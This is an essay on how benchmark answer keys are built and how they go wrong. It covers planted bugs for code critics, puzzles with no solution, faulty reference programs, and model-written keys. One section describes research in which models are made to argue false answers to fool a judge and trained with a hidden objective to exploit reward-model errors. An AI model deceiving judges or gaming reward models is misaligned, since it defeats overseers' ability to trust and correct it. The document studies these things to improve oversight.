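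A haystack is also tidier than a real collection of documents. The model writes each document separately, so none of them refers to or corrects another. An analyst reading real reports has to notice these references and corrections and decide how much they matter.

### Long inputs in 2026

Some of the synthetic tests still in use in late 2026 have more reliable answer keys because they don't use realistic prose. GraphWalks, which OpenAI published in 2025, presents a network as a long list of one-way links between nodes. *Trace as State* (2026) describes two kinds of GraphWalks question. In the first, the model being tested must list the nodes that a search from a given starting node reaches at a given depth, which is at most ten steps in the paper's sample. In the second, it must list a node's "parents", the nodes that link directly to it. A short program can compute the exact answers, so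 neither the key nor the scoring requires a model.

*TrajLong* (2026) uses several other synthetic benchmarks. In MRCR, the model must reproduce one particular response from a long conversation full of similar requests. GSM-Infinite generates arithmetic problems and lets the maker adjust the amount of reasoning and distracting text separately. Oolong-Synth is closest to the late-invoice example, since the model must interpret many text records individually and then count or compare them.

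GraphWalks scores have risen quickly. For searches with fewer than 128,000 tokens, AI Stats' *graphwalks bfs lt 128k* lists OpenAI's o3 at 77.3% in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 at 93% in March 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that Claude Mythos had scored 80% on GraphWalks in results reported by Anthropic, while earlier models had stayed below 40%, and suggested that this kind of test might soon stop being useful. The next month, according to Agentpedia's account of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 79.4 on searches through a million tokens and 97.5 on the parents task at that length.

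GraphWalks has an almost perfect answer key, and its maker can always generate a longer list of links. But the test may not matter much, because a model with access to a computer could answer the question with a few lines of code, and hardly anyone needs a model to do the task unaided. Summary of a Haystack has a less reliable answer key, but it tests a task that people do give to models.

### Planting errors to test a reviewer

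A benchmark maker can also plant errors to test how well a reviewer finds them. Material without planted errors works poorly for this because nobody knows how many errors it contains, and a reviewer who approves everything will look good if most of the work is sound.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to put subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code. The programmers also ran a critic, a language model that writes reviews, and tried to make sure that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the altered code, spending about 50 minutes on each example. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model the researchers had trained to write such reviews, also reviewed the code.

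Both models caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. People who compared the reviews without knowing who had written them preferred the models' reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time.

For comparison, the researchers used bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that a contractor had already caught. Raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews of these to human ones 63% of the time, a smaller margin than with inserted bugs. Its advantage over ChatGPT was also larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and the researchers found that CriticGPT had learned to overlook kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Lample and Charton saw the same dependence on the generator with integrals, though here people inserted the bugs.

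The natural bugs are an imperfect comparison because each was easy enough for somebody to have caught, and they were less severe on average. A set of natural bugs that people tend to miss would be more useful, and McAleese and colleagues tried something close to it with competition programming problems. They showed contractors two of ChatGPT's solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and gave them 20 minutes to choose without running the code. An early version of the critic made no significant difference to how often they chose correctly, so success with planted bugs did not guarantee success on this task. The researchers suspect that they had used too little computing on the critic compared with what it took to find the solutions.

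*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach beyond code. Three of its five datasets contain planted errors. For the first, GPT-4 corrupted a step in expert solutions to mathematics and science problems, and the researchers checked and revised the results, which left 95 usable questions. For the second, GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions to graduate-level science questions, and experts edited 165 of the 198 drafts, aiming for errors that would fool a non-expert. For the third, GPT-4 planted a bug in each program, and the researchers kept only the programs that failed a test.

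The other two datasets contain errors that models made without being asked to, and experts often disagreed about them. Two reviewers read each of 2,383 model-written sentences about surgery, and only one reviewer objected to 479 of them. On 97 of 319 medical questions, neither of the two clinicians consulted gave the answer in the official key. Recchia and colleagues left such cases out of their main scores. Planting an error avoids most of this problem, because whoever planted it knows what they changed.

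The test scored models on whether they could tell if a solution was flawed and whether they could identify the flaw. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as the leading models at telling whether a solution was flawed, but much worse at identifying the flaw. Scoring only the first task would have missed this difference.

### Planted arguments and planted objectives

Researchers who study scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot judge unaided. In debate, for instance, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, compare such procedures by planting a whole dishonest argument. They take a question with a known answer and instruct a model to argue for the true answer in one run and a false answer in another. Each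 time, a judge reports how probable it finds the answer that the model argued for. If these probabilities are $p_{\text{true}}$ and $p_{\text{false}}$, the score is

$$\log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}} .$$

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to the true answer and 0.6 to the false one, the score is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. A positive score means a model gains more under this procedure by telling the truth.

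A judge can reach the right answer most of the time without providing any oversight. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose its own side on grade-school word problems, it argued for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so a judge who believed whatever it said would be right just as often. This weakness shows only when someone makes the model argue for wrong answers.

In a small trial with 100 such problems, debate scored highest. Letting the judge question a single model did worse than having the judge answer alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how well a model instructed to lie imitates one that lies without being told to.

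Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, came closer to the second kind of model. Developers often train a model with a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The researchers taught a model about supposed errors in reward models and trained it to exploit some of them. To check whether it had learned a general objective, they tested it on errors they had described to it but never trained it to exploit, and it exploited those too.

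Four teams who knew nothing about the hidden objective then looked for worrying behavior and its cause. Three found the objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. Because the researchers had chosen the objective, they could tell which teams were right, which nobody can do when a model's objectives are unknown.

The table shows how much of each scoring procedure rests on the planted answer and how much still needs a judge.

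| Test | Scored directly against the planted or known answer | Decided by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a Haystack | Which documents the summary should cite | GPT-4o decides whether the summary conveys each insight |
| GraphWalks | The whole answer | Nothing |
| McAleese and colleagues | Nothing | People decide whether a review mentions the inserted bug and whether its other claims are true |
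| Recchia and colleagues | Whether a solution is flawed | A Claude model decides whether a description of the flaw matches the recorded one |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Which answer is true | GPT-4o mini supplies the probabilities |

The last row uses a model judge deliberately, to find out how easily a judge can be fooled. In the other rows, the judge's mistakes introduce errors into the score.

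### Errors that look planted

Planting an error may leave traces that help a reviewer notice it. The edited line might differ in style from the rest of the program, or a comment might still describe what the code did before the edit. A reviewer could then score well by looking for signs of editing.

McAleese and colleagues tested for this by training classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers had difficulty, but performance improved steadily with size. This rules out very crude giveaways, but larger classifiers might have improved either by understanding the bugs or by picking up fainter traces of editing. More reassuringly, in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A stronger test would include code that programmers had edited without breaking it, because a reviewer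 who relied on signs of editing would raise false alarms there.

Benchmark makers can discard the errors that a model finds easily, as the groups of McAleese and Recchia did. The remaining errors are subtler, but their difficulty is tied to that model. Recchia and colleagues chose their medical questions so that a particular version of GPT-4 would do no better than chance, so comparing that version with other models on those questions would be unfair.

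Errors are also far more common in material with planted errors than in most real work, and reviewers who expect them may behave differently. Partway through the medical study, Recchia and colleagues told their clinicians that the model got most of these questions wrong. One clinician, who answered every question, agreed with the model 69% of the time before this and 58% afterwards, while that clinician's agreement with the official key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians, as a group, hardly changed. This evidence is thin, but it is a reason to worry about using planted errors to predict how carefully people will review ordinary work.

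Using natural errors avoids these problems. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,068 bugs that the maintainers of 100 software projects eventually fixed. It restored each project to a version that contained many of its bugs at once and asked AI agents to find and fix as many as possible. Hidden tests check whether each fix works. The best agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of the bugs. On a subset of 20 projects, giving it the original bug reports raised its success rate from 4.8% to 75.3%, so most of the difficulty lay in finding the bugs.

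### Errors that nobody planted

Natural bugs don't have signs of planting, but nobody has a complete list of them. A list of planted errors is also incomplete if the material already had faults. Suppose a program has one planted bug and three that nobody knows about. A reviewer who reports only the planted bug gets full marks, while one who reports only the other three scores zero, or less if the scoring rule penalizes false alarms, even though the second reviewer has done more for the program's users.

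Real errors in supposedly clean material are unlikely to be rare. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 write arguments about whether 648 programs worked. Human annotators found faults in 323 of the arguments that reached the right conclusion. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, reviewers looked at the answer again, and in 24% of these cases they said the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without CriticGPT's help, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, and reviewers may have believed some false criticisms. But even a fraction of that 24% would mean a good many real errors.

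Summary of a Haystack has a similar problem. About a fifth of the documents human annotators cited were not listed in the key. Most of these citations were probably mistakes, but some of the documents may have contained an insight that nobody had assigned to them.

Even a planted error can have more than one fair description. When Recchia and colleagues gave a language model both the correct and the flawed versions of their science solutions and asked for the first error, its answer matched the recorded error 74% of the time. A reviewer could therefore be marked wrong despite having good reason to place the error one step earlier.

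Counting only the planted errors that a reviewer finds avoids penalizing correct extra findings, but it also leaves false ones unpenalized, so the best strategy is to complain about everything. McAleese and colleagues found that the models that invented more bugs also caught more of the real ones. They therefore had people rate invented bugs and trivial complaints separately, but raters agreed less about these than about whether a review had mentioned the inserted bug. Planted errors reliably measure what a reviewer misses. To measure how much of the rest of a review is true, someone has to judge each claim, which may be impossible on hard-to-judge material.

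SWE-sweep has the same gap. Lieret and colleagues reproduced 9,057 bugs, but their quality checks removed more than half, for example because nobody could have recognized the behavior as wrong from the code alone. An agent would get no credit for fixing one of these, or for fixing a bug that nobody had reported. Only 17% to 28% of the files that agents changed were also changed in the recorded fixes, and nobody knows how many of the changes to other files were improvements. Lieret and colleagues would like to give credit for unreported bugs, but they would first need a way to confirm that a proposed bug is real without a known fix to compare it with.

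## How wrong answers enter a generated key

The defender's second premise is that the recorded answers are right often enough to support the benchmark's intended comparison. When a program computes the answer key, a bug can produce wrong answers for every item that reaches the faulty line. Mistakes in a key written by a language model are more scattered, and somebody usually has to read the items to find them.

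### Puzzles without a solution

A benchmark can also go wrong when it has no recorded answers. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested language models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one of them, River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people when there were two or three actor-agent pairs, and three people when there were more. The model proposed a list of crossings, and a simulator checked it.

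*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) reported that models' accuracy fell to zero as puzzles grew, and presented this as evidence of a fundamental limit on their reasoning. The same month, Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three had no solution, so the study had marked models as failing puzzles that were impossible to solve.

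The simulator worked as intended. After each move, it checked that the boat was not overloaded, that the passengers had started on the boat's side and that no actor was with the wrong agent. At the end, it checked that everyone had crossed. With six pairs, every possible list of moves either breaks a rule or leaves somebody behind, so the simulator correctly rejected them all. The mistake was to conclude from a rejected list that the model had failed. That conclusion holds only if the puzzle has a solution, and checking the moves does not establish that it has one.

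A maker who starts from a solution, as in backward generation, can't make this mistake. Shojaee and colleagues started from the number of pairs and the size of the boat, but they could still have searched for a solution by computer. Six pairs and a boat make 13 things, each on one of two banks, so there are only $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ arrangements to explore.

It is less clear how much the error mattered. Lawsen argues that models received zeros for correctly recognizing an impossible puzzle, but gives no example of such a response. Shojaee and colleagues analyzed only responses in the requested format, which included a list of moves, so a plain statement that the puzzle had no solution may not have been counted as right or wrong. In a revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking*, they restrict the analysis to puzzles with fewer than six pairs, but do not say that the larger ones are unsolvable.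 They also reply, rightly, that most of the failures began at three pairs, where the puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings, so the impossible puzzles extended a run of zeros that had started on solvable ones.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiment with only solvable puzzles. A boat for two can take at most three pairs across and a boat for three at most five, while a boat for four can take any number. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each puzzle. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, but reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four.

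The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because the solution takes 197 crossings but very little ingenuity. In a boat for four, two pairs can repeatedly cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, so no actor ever leaves their agent. The replication also used a different model, so it doesn't show how the models Apple tested would have done. It does show that the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues correctly state which puzzles are solvable, but they repeat the original error in their discussion, where they treat more than five pairs in a boat for three as one of the easier cases.

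### A tax form with one step missing

Programs that do compute answers can make errors that are harder to notice. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public benchmarks in which a model applies written rules to a particular case. They chose benchmarks whose data or code they could inspect. Language models helped with much of the reading, and no legal or tax experts took part. The audit is therefore good evidence that particular faults exist, especially where the arithmetic is simple, but not of how common they are.

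One of the nine, RuleArena, includes 300 tax cases. The tested model must work out how much a person owes or should get back, and a reference program does the same calculation from the contents of each case to produce the answer key. On line 22 of the tax form, the taxpayer subtracts credits from tax and enters zero if the result is negative. The program did the subtraction but did not change negative results to zero.

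In one case the tax was \$7,102 and the credits were \$8,192, so the program carried forward −\$1,090 instead of zero. Other taxes minus payments came to \$703. Under the form's rules, the person owes \$703, but the key had $-1{,}090 + 703 = -387$, a refund of \$387, so the scorer rejected the correct answer.

In general, if $t$ is the tax, $c$ the credits, $o$ other taxes and $p$ payments, the two calculations are

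$$a_{\text{key}} = (t - c) + o - p, \qquad a_{\text{form}} = \max(0,\, t - c) + o - p .$$

The missing step affects the answer only when credits exceed tax. When Xiao and Cai restored it, 27 of the 300 answers changed: 3 among the 100 easiest cases, 11 among the middle 100 and 13 among the hardest 100. The bug therefore made the harder levels look harder than they were.

Xiao and Cai then rescored existing responses from three models against the corrected key. Accepted answers rose by 15 for Haiku 5.5, 20 for GPT6 Luna and 25 for Gemma 4 31B, so the bug had lowered some models' scores more than others. Of the 61 newly accepted responses, 48 explicitly applied the rule the program had left out.

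Another part of RuleArena's code, which analyzes the rules one by one, did include the missing step, so comparing the two pieces of code would have exposed the bug. The corrected key may contain other errors, because the materials for all 300 cases omit an amount that the program assumes is zero, and Xiao and Cai did not change that assumption.

### Two errors that cancel out

A faulty program can also produce a correct answer. DeonticBench, another of the nine, supplies statutes and the facts of a case. Each item comes with a reference program in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules.

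In one tax case, Alice's father Bob is her dependent. The statute grants an exemption of \$2,000 each for the taxpayer and every dependent, so the total should be \$4,000. The program reaches \$4,000 by counting Bob twice. It can prove in two ways that Bob is a dependent, and it adds an exemption for each proof instead of each person. It leaves Alice out because it has no exemption for the taxpayer.

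The final tax, \$25,055.08, is close enough to the key for the scorer to accept it. Fixing only the double counting would lower the exemption to \$2,000 and raise the tax by \$620, which would make the answer wrong.

This matters because DeonticBench released the programs for analysis and training. For a taxpayer with no dependents, the same code would presumably allow no exemption at all. Another program checks whether a couple with a taxable income of \$42,876 owes \$7,208. It correctly answers yes, but it omits the lower limits of some tax brackets, so it can also derive \$5,820 and \$964. It would probably also have answered yes if the question had been whether the couple owed \$964.

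Xiao and Cai screened 618 of these programs and found discrepancies in 20, although the official scorer had accepted the output of every one. To find most of these, they had to compare the code with the rules or try modified cases. So a program can match known answers and still be unsafe for making new items, which is its purpose in a synthetic benchmark.

### Why rerunning a program does not verify it

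OpenExempt generates bankruptcy cases with questions about how much of the debtors' property the law protects from creditors. One task is to find the largest amount of each asset that each legal provision can protect. For a car worth \$8,200, the answer key gives \$4,450 as the maximum under one provision. In a later task, the key lists the full \$8,200 as protected under the same provision.

The data behind the item allow two claims for the car, with a combined limit of \$8,900. The code for the first task stops after one claim, but the code for the later task can make a second. Xiao and Cai found 38 such conflicts in 33 of 100 items. They do not determine which amounts are legally correct, but an allocation cannot properly exceed the maximum.

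They also reran the code for the first task on 300 items, and it reproduced every published answer, including the inconsistent ones. This is expected because the code made only one claim when it generated the key, just as it does now. Rerunning a reference program can show that somebody edited the key by hand, used another version of the code or relied on random numbers, but not that the programmer misread a rule. RuleArena's program, for example, would have returned the same \$387 refund every time.

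Testing a reference program requires a result from another source. A tester can work a case by hand or write a second program independently, as Weyuker suggested for programs without an oracle. They can also compare the program's output with another part of the benchmark that should agree with it, which is how the conflict in OpenExempt was found.

It is also worth feeding the recorded answers to the scorer to test whether it accepts them. On LegalBench's tax questions, the recorded answers score only 92 out of 96, because the scoring formula rejects every possible answer when the correct amount is zero. The scorer also deletes decimal points, so it read one model's \$259,487.13 as 25,948,713. When Xiao and Cai fixed both faults, the number of accepted answers from each of the three models rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91. This check would also have exposed the River Crossing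 problem, since nobody could have found a correct answer to feed in, but it would have missed RuleArena's wrong key because it doesn't test whether the recorded answers are correct.

Wrong values can also spread from one task to the next. OpenExempt includes the amounts from the first task in later questions, as steps already solved. To see whether this did any harm, Xiao and Cai turned 69 of those questions into a simpler task and added assumptions that settled the correct amounts. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

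| | Published amounts | Corrected amounts | No amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT6 Luna | 66 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 64 | 69 |

The published amounts badly misled only one model, but all three did best without any help. These are single runs, so differences of a few questions may be due to chance.

### When a language model writes the key

Benchmark makers usually generate items with a language model in four steps. The maker picks a source document, a model writes a question about it, the model records the answer it finds there, and another model call removes items that seem faulty. Errors can enter at every step. The document may be wrong, the question may have several good answers, the model may misread the passage, and the filter may keep a bad item or discard a good but difficult one.

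Some systems generate benchmarks without a source document. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchMaker, which needs only a short description of the skill to test. One model writes a question, a line of reasoning and an answer, checking each part as it goes. The same model then answers the question several times. If its most common answer differs from the recorded one, it compares the reasoning behind the two and chooses between them.

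Several groups have had people check items that models wrote, but they counted different things as faults.

| Benchmark | Who checked | Items checked | What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBencher, by Li and colleagues | Crowd workers | A sample | Wrong answers | 5% wrong |
| OKBench | Human reviewers | 200 questions, and a sample of answers | Clear questions, and answers that match the news article | 92% clear, all sampled answers matched |
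| MMEnterprise-Bench | Three annotators | 50 that a model had already accepted | Faulty items | None rejected |
| BenchMaker, by Yuan and colleagues | The researchers | 80 chosen at random | Wrong answers and confusing questions | 3 wrong, 3 confusing |

Yuan and colleagues report an error rate of 7.5%, compared with the 5% that Li and colleagues report for AutoBencher. Counting only wrong answers, as Li and colleagues did, would lower the 7.5% to 3.75%. With 80 items, the 7.5% result is also compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 16%. Li and colleagues compare their 5% with the 1% to 5% of wrong labels in benchmarks that people make, so models seem somewhat error-prone but still usable for writing items on ordinary material. However, all of these checks concern items that people can judge.

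Using another model as the checker is cheaper but less reliable. A model judge flagged 5 of the same 80 BenchMaker items. It caught 3 of the 6 that the researchers had found faulty, and its other 2 flags were probably false alarms.

### Looking for hard items can turn up wrong ones

Benchmark makers usually want difficult items, and an item with a wrong answer in the key looks difficult. Yuan and colleagues measure an item's difficulty by how often the generator's attempts disagree with the recorded answer. If the generator records a wrong answer when it writes an item but solves the problem correctly on every later attempt, all those attempts will disagree with the key, and the item will get the highest possible difficulty rating. BenchMaker's comparison of the two lines of reasoning should catch many such cases, but not all.

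Yuan and colleagues' experiments with mathematics problems are consistent with this. When they added the two procedures for catching wrong answers, a model judge's rating of the key rose from 0.660 to 0.987, on a scale where a human-written benchmark scores 1. The tested models' error rate on the hardest items fell from 54.8% to 43.4%. They suggest that wrong answers in the key had been making the models look worse than they were. They then added methods for writing harder and more varied problems. The error rate rose to 65.0%, but the rating of the key fell to 0.922, so some of the added difficulty may again have come from wrong answers in the key.

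AutoBencher also searches for topics on which models do badly, but wrong answers in its key cannot explain most of its difficulty. The best model missed 47.5% of the science questions, and crowd workers judged only 7.2% of the key's science answers wrong.

### What the generator knows that the tested model does not

Defenders of model-written items reply that the generator need not be more capable than the tested model if it has extra information, which Li and colleagues call privileged information. AutoBencher's generator has Wikipedia articles, Python and a translation model, so it can write questions in English and then have them translated into other languages.

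This advantage is real. ChatGPT correctly answered more than 97% of the questions in LM-Examiner, an earlier benchmark that a model wrote from memory, but only about 60% of AutoBencher's questions. Errors in about 5% of the key would explain only a small part of the difference.

Drawing answers from a source text keeps the key correct if the text is right, the model reads it correctly and the question has only one good answer. One AutoBencher item fails the last condition. It asks for a byproduct of Henry Ford's decision to pay his workers much more, and the recorded answer is that the workers could afford to become customers. Someone who answered that fewer workers quit would also be right, but would not match the key. The source article can support the recorded answer without ruling out others.

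Tools have a similar weakness, because the model still decides what to calculate. AutoBencher includes questions on the probability of two dependent events. One example is the chance of rolling a one on a die and then getting tails on a coin. The recorded answer, about 0.083, is correct, but these events are independent, so the question tests the wrong topic. A reviewer who checked only the answers would accept it.

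The tested models also had to answer without Python, so the generator's advantage in mathematics came partly from the rules of the test. A test of how models perform with their usual tools would lose that part of the advantage.

BenchMaker's generator relies only on more computation, without a source or a tool. Answering a question many times and taking the most common answer removes errors that vary between attempts, but not a misunderstanding that the model repeats every time. The tested model can also make many attempts, and if it is stronger than the generator, it may be right where the generator's most common answer is wrong. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as their default generator, and by late 2026 almost any model worth testing was stronger.

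The defense is most convincing when the maker created the fact being tested, as with the 412 late invoices. The maker then has no source to misread, and the tested model cannot know the answer better than the maker does, however skilled it is or however much computation it uses. For every other item, the extra information has to settle the item's specific question, and somebody has to check that it does.

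### Answers that depend on something left out

Extra information can cause errors when the answer depends on it but the question omits it. ShARC, a benchmark in Xiao and Cai's audit, asks models to apply a rule or, if they need more facts, to ask for them. Two of its items are identical in everything the model sees. In both, a person in Minnesota who plans to study nursing asks about a benefit program for Native Americans. The recorded response to one item is to ask whether the person is Native American. The recorded response to the other is "No", based on a note, hidden from the tested model, that the person is not.

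LegalBench has an item with a similar fault. The question is whether Alice owes \$24,056 under a section of the tax code. The recorded answer is "yes", which is correct under the full statute. But the excerpt in the question leaves out the tax rates, so a model can work out the answer only if it already knows them.

A computer can easily find identical items with different answers, without anyone having to judge them. PolicyGuardBench gives a model a policy and a summary of what a web-browsing agent did, and asks whether the agent violated the policy. Among its 59,997 items, Xiao and Cai found 279 groups, containing 780 items in total, in which the inputs were identical word for word but the recorded answers differed. The benchmark's makers had already issued a stricter release, which moved items between the training and test sets to remove overlap, but all the conflicts remained.

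The test set of the stricter release has 60 groups of identical items with conflicting labels, containing 143 of its 11,545 items. If a group has two items labeled "violation" and one labeled "no violation", a model that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least one label. Across all 60 groups, such a model must disagree with at least 61 labels, or about 0.5% of the test set. Other errors may be far more numerous, since this method cannot detect a wrong label on an item that has no duplicate.

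This also doesn't mean that 61 labels are wrong. A summary may omit the one action that made the difference, and then both labels could be right about what the agents did, even though the summary alone would not justify either.

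## What wrong answers in the key do to scores and rankings

The effect of a key's errors on a model's score depends on whether the model makes the same mistakes as the key. An error rate of about 5%, like that of AutoBencher's key, therefore does not take five points off every score. Most of the consequences can be worked out with arithmetic.

### The score under a faulty key

Suppose that a share $k$ of the recorded answers are right. Let $a$ be the tested model's accuracy on the items where the key is right, and let $m$ be the chance that the model repeats the key's mistake on an item where the key is wrong. The model can earn a point only by answering correctly where the key is right or by giving the recorded wrong answer where it is not. Its expected score is therefore

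$$S = k\,a + (1-k)\,m .$$

The table applies this to three models and a key that is 90% right.

| Tested model | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 90% |
| Gives the recorded answer every time | 90% | 100% |
| Right on 90% of items, with mistakes unrelated to the key's | 90% | 81% |

The last two models are equally accurate, but their scores are 19 points apart.

The format of the questions affects $m$. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so a model that gets it wrong always matches a wrong key. With four options, a model that chooses its wrong answers at random will match a third of the time. When models write their own answers, unrelated mistakes hardly ever coincide. If the model is equally accurate on all items, and $q$ is the chance that one of its mistakes is the same as the key's, then $m = (1-a)q$ and

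$$S = k\,a + (1-k)(1-a)\,q .$$

The third row of the table assumes $q = 0$. With true-or-false questions, where $q = 1$, the score would be 82%.

### When a ranking reverses

If the key's mistakes have nothing to do with any tested model's mistakes, they compress the scale but leave the order alone. With $k = 0.9$ and $q = 0$, a four-point difference in accuracy becomes a 3.6-point difference in score. To reverse the order, the less accurate model has to match the key's mistakes more often. For models A and B,

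$$S_A - S_B = k\,(a_A - a_B) - (1-k)\,(m_B - m_A).$$

So if A is more accurate where the key is right, B still comes out ahead when

$$m_B - m_A > \frac{k}{1-k}\,(a_A - a_B).$$

The factor $k/(1-k)$ is 9 for a key that is 90% right and 19 for one that is 95% right. With the 95% key, B can overcome a one-point deficit only by matching the key's mistakes at least 19 points more often than A does.

Model B can outscore a more accurate model A if B resembles the model that wrote the key, because B may then repeat many of the key's mistakes. Suppose the key is 90% right. Where the key is right, A has 96% accuracy and B has 92%. Where it is wrong, A matches 5% of its mistakes and B matches 60%. Then A scores 86.9% and B scores 88.8%. If both answer correctly whenever they don't match a wrong key, A's true accuracy is 95.9% and B's is 86.8%, so B scores about two points higher despite being about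 nine points less accurate.

Some evidence suggests that rankings are fairly robust when no model has this advantage. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) tests whether models can predict how a program's running time and memory use grow with its input. The paper reports very few changes in the order of models when labels were deliberately corrupted, even with about 15% of them wrong. It explains that a wrong label is wrong for every model, so wrong labels tend to lower all the scores together. But unlike a label corrupted in a simulation, a label written by a language model may well resemble one particular model's mistakes.

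An older study of image recognition, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), is less reassuring. It took test sets in which some labels were known to be wrong and gradually removed correctly labeled images to raise the share of wrong labels. At each step, it compared models' accuracy under the original and corrected labels. When wrong labels were common, the model that scored highest under the original labels was less likely to be the best one.

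### The ceiling set by the generator

When a language model generates the answer key, the formula implies that a model that is always right scores $k$, the share of answers that the generator recorded correctly. Any model that scores higher must be repeating some of the generator's mistakes.

Suppose the generator records answers to 1,000 items and gets 900 of them right. If it later takes its own test and gives the same answers, it scores 1,000. A successor that corrects 60 of the 100 mistakes and makes no new ones scores 940, and a perfect model scores 900, so scores fall as models improve on the generator.

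Errors in the key have less effect on the scores of models much weaker than the generator. The generator correctly answers most of the items these models get wrong, so their scores rise as they improve. As they catch up, a larger share of their remaining mistakes is on items where the key is also wrong. Correcting one of those mistakes earns nothing, or loses a point if the model's old answer matched the key. A generated key is therefore least reliable for comparing the strongest models, which people most want to compare.

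The ceiling depends on how accurate the generator was when it wrote the key. If it had extra information then, as AutoBencher's generator did, it may have been more accurate than it is when it takes the test. A model that labels difficult material by judgment alone has no such help. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of models that evaluate other models' work, used 54 directories of code. Human experts scored 15, and a model calibrated against those experts labeled the other 39. The researchers acknowledge that, for most of the set, their agreement results therefore measure agreement with that model's labels.

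### Choosing hard items concentrates the errors

Makers of difficult benchmarks often discard items that current models answer correctly. This raises the key's error rate, because items with wrong recorded answers look difficult and tend to stay in.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of which have wrong answers in the key, and a model answers 95% of items correctly. The model fails about 48 of the 950 items with a correct key. On the other 50, it gives the right answer to 47 or 48, and the scorer marks them all wrong. It gets the remaining two or three wrong, probably in a different way from the key, so it appears to fail 97 or 98 items in total. If the benchmark's maker keeps only these items, the key's error rate rises from 5% to 51%.

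The effect depends heavily on how good the model is. The table uses the same 1,000 items and assumes that the model never matches a wrong recorded answer.

| Model's accuracy | Apparent failures | Share of them with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 80% | 240 | 21% |
| 95% | 98 | 51% |
| 99% | 60 | 84% |

Keeping only the items that several models fail raises the share of wrong keys further. If three models were each right 95% of the time and their mistakes were independent, all three would fail only about one in 8,000 correctly keyed items, so nearly every item kept would have a wrong key. In practice, models tend to fail on the same items, so more correctly keyed items would be kept.

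The share of wrong keys among apparent failures can also be well below half. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks and flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the key. An automated checker that could search for evidence reviewed 998 of them. It confirmed 238 key errors (23.8%) and classified 653 flags as false alarms. The 23.8% applies only to flagged questions, and the error rate across the full benchmarks is presumably much lower.

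### Humanity's Last Exam

People wrote the answer keys in two of the best-documented cases. These cases are therefore evidence of what happens when benchmark makers select questions for difficulty, but not of how often models put wrong answers in a key.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, with answers short enough for automatic grading. As Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe, contributors first tried each question on several leading models. A question with a free-form answer could go forward only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model succeeded. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. If 5% of the attempts had come with a wrong answer, nearly all of those 3,500 would have passed too, and they would have made up 27% of the 13,000.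 (This is only an illustration, since some attempts were probably new versions of an earlier question.)

Human reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then had to find the errors, but the organizers did not expect them to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. After two rounds of auditing, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. For biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count. An expert's disagreement does not prove an answer wrong. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that settled the answer and that the others had missed.

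A team at Alibaba later reviewed all 2,500 questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and classified 689 as uncertain. Not all of the 1,143 had wrong answers, because some revisions changed only the accompanying explanation. Faulty recorded answers were usually incorrect, rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted.

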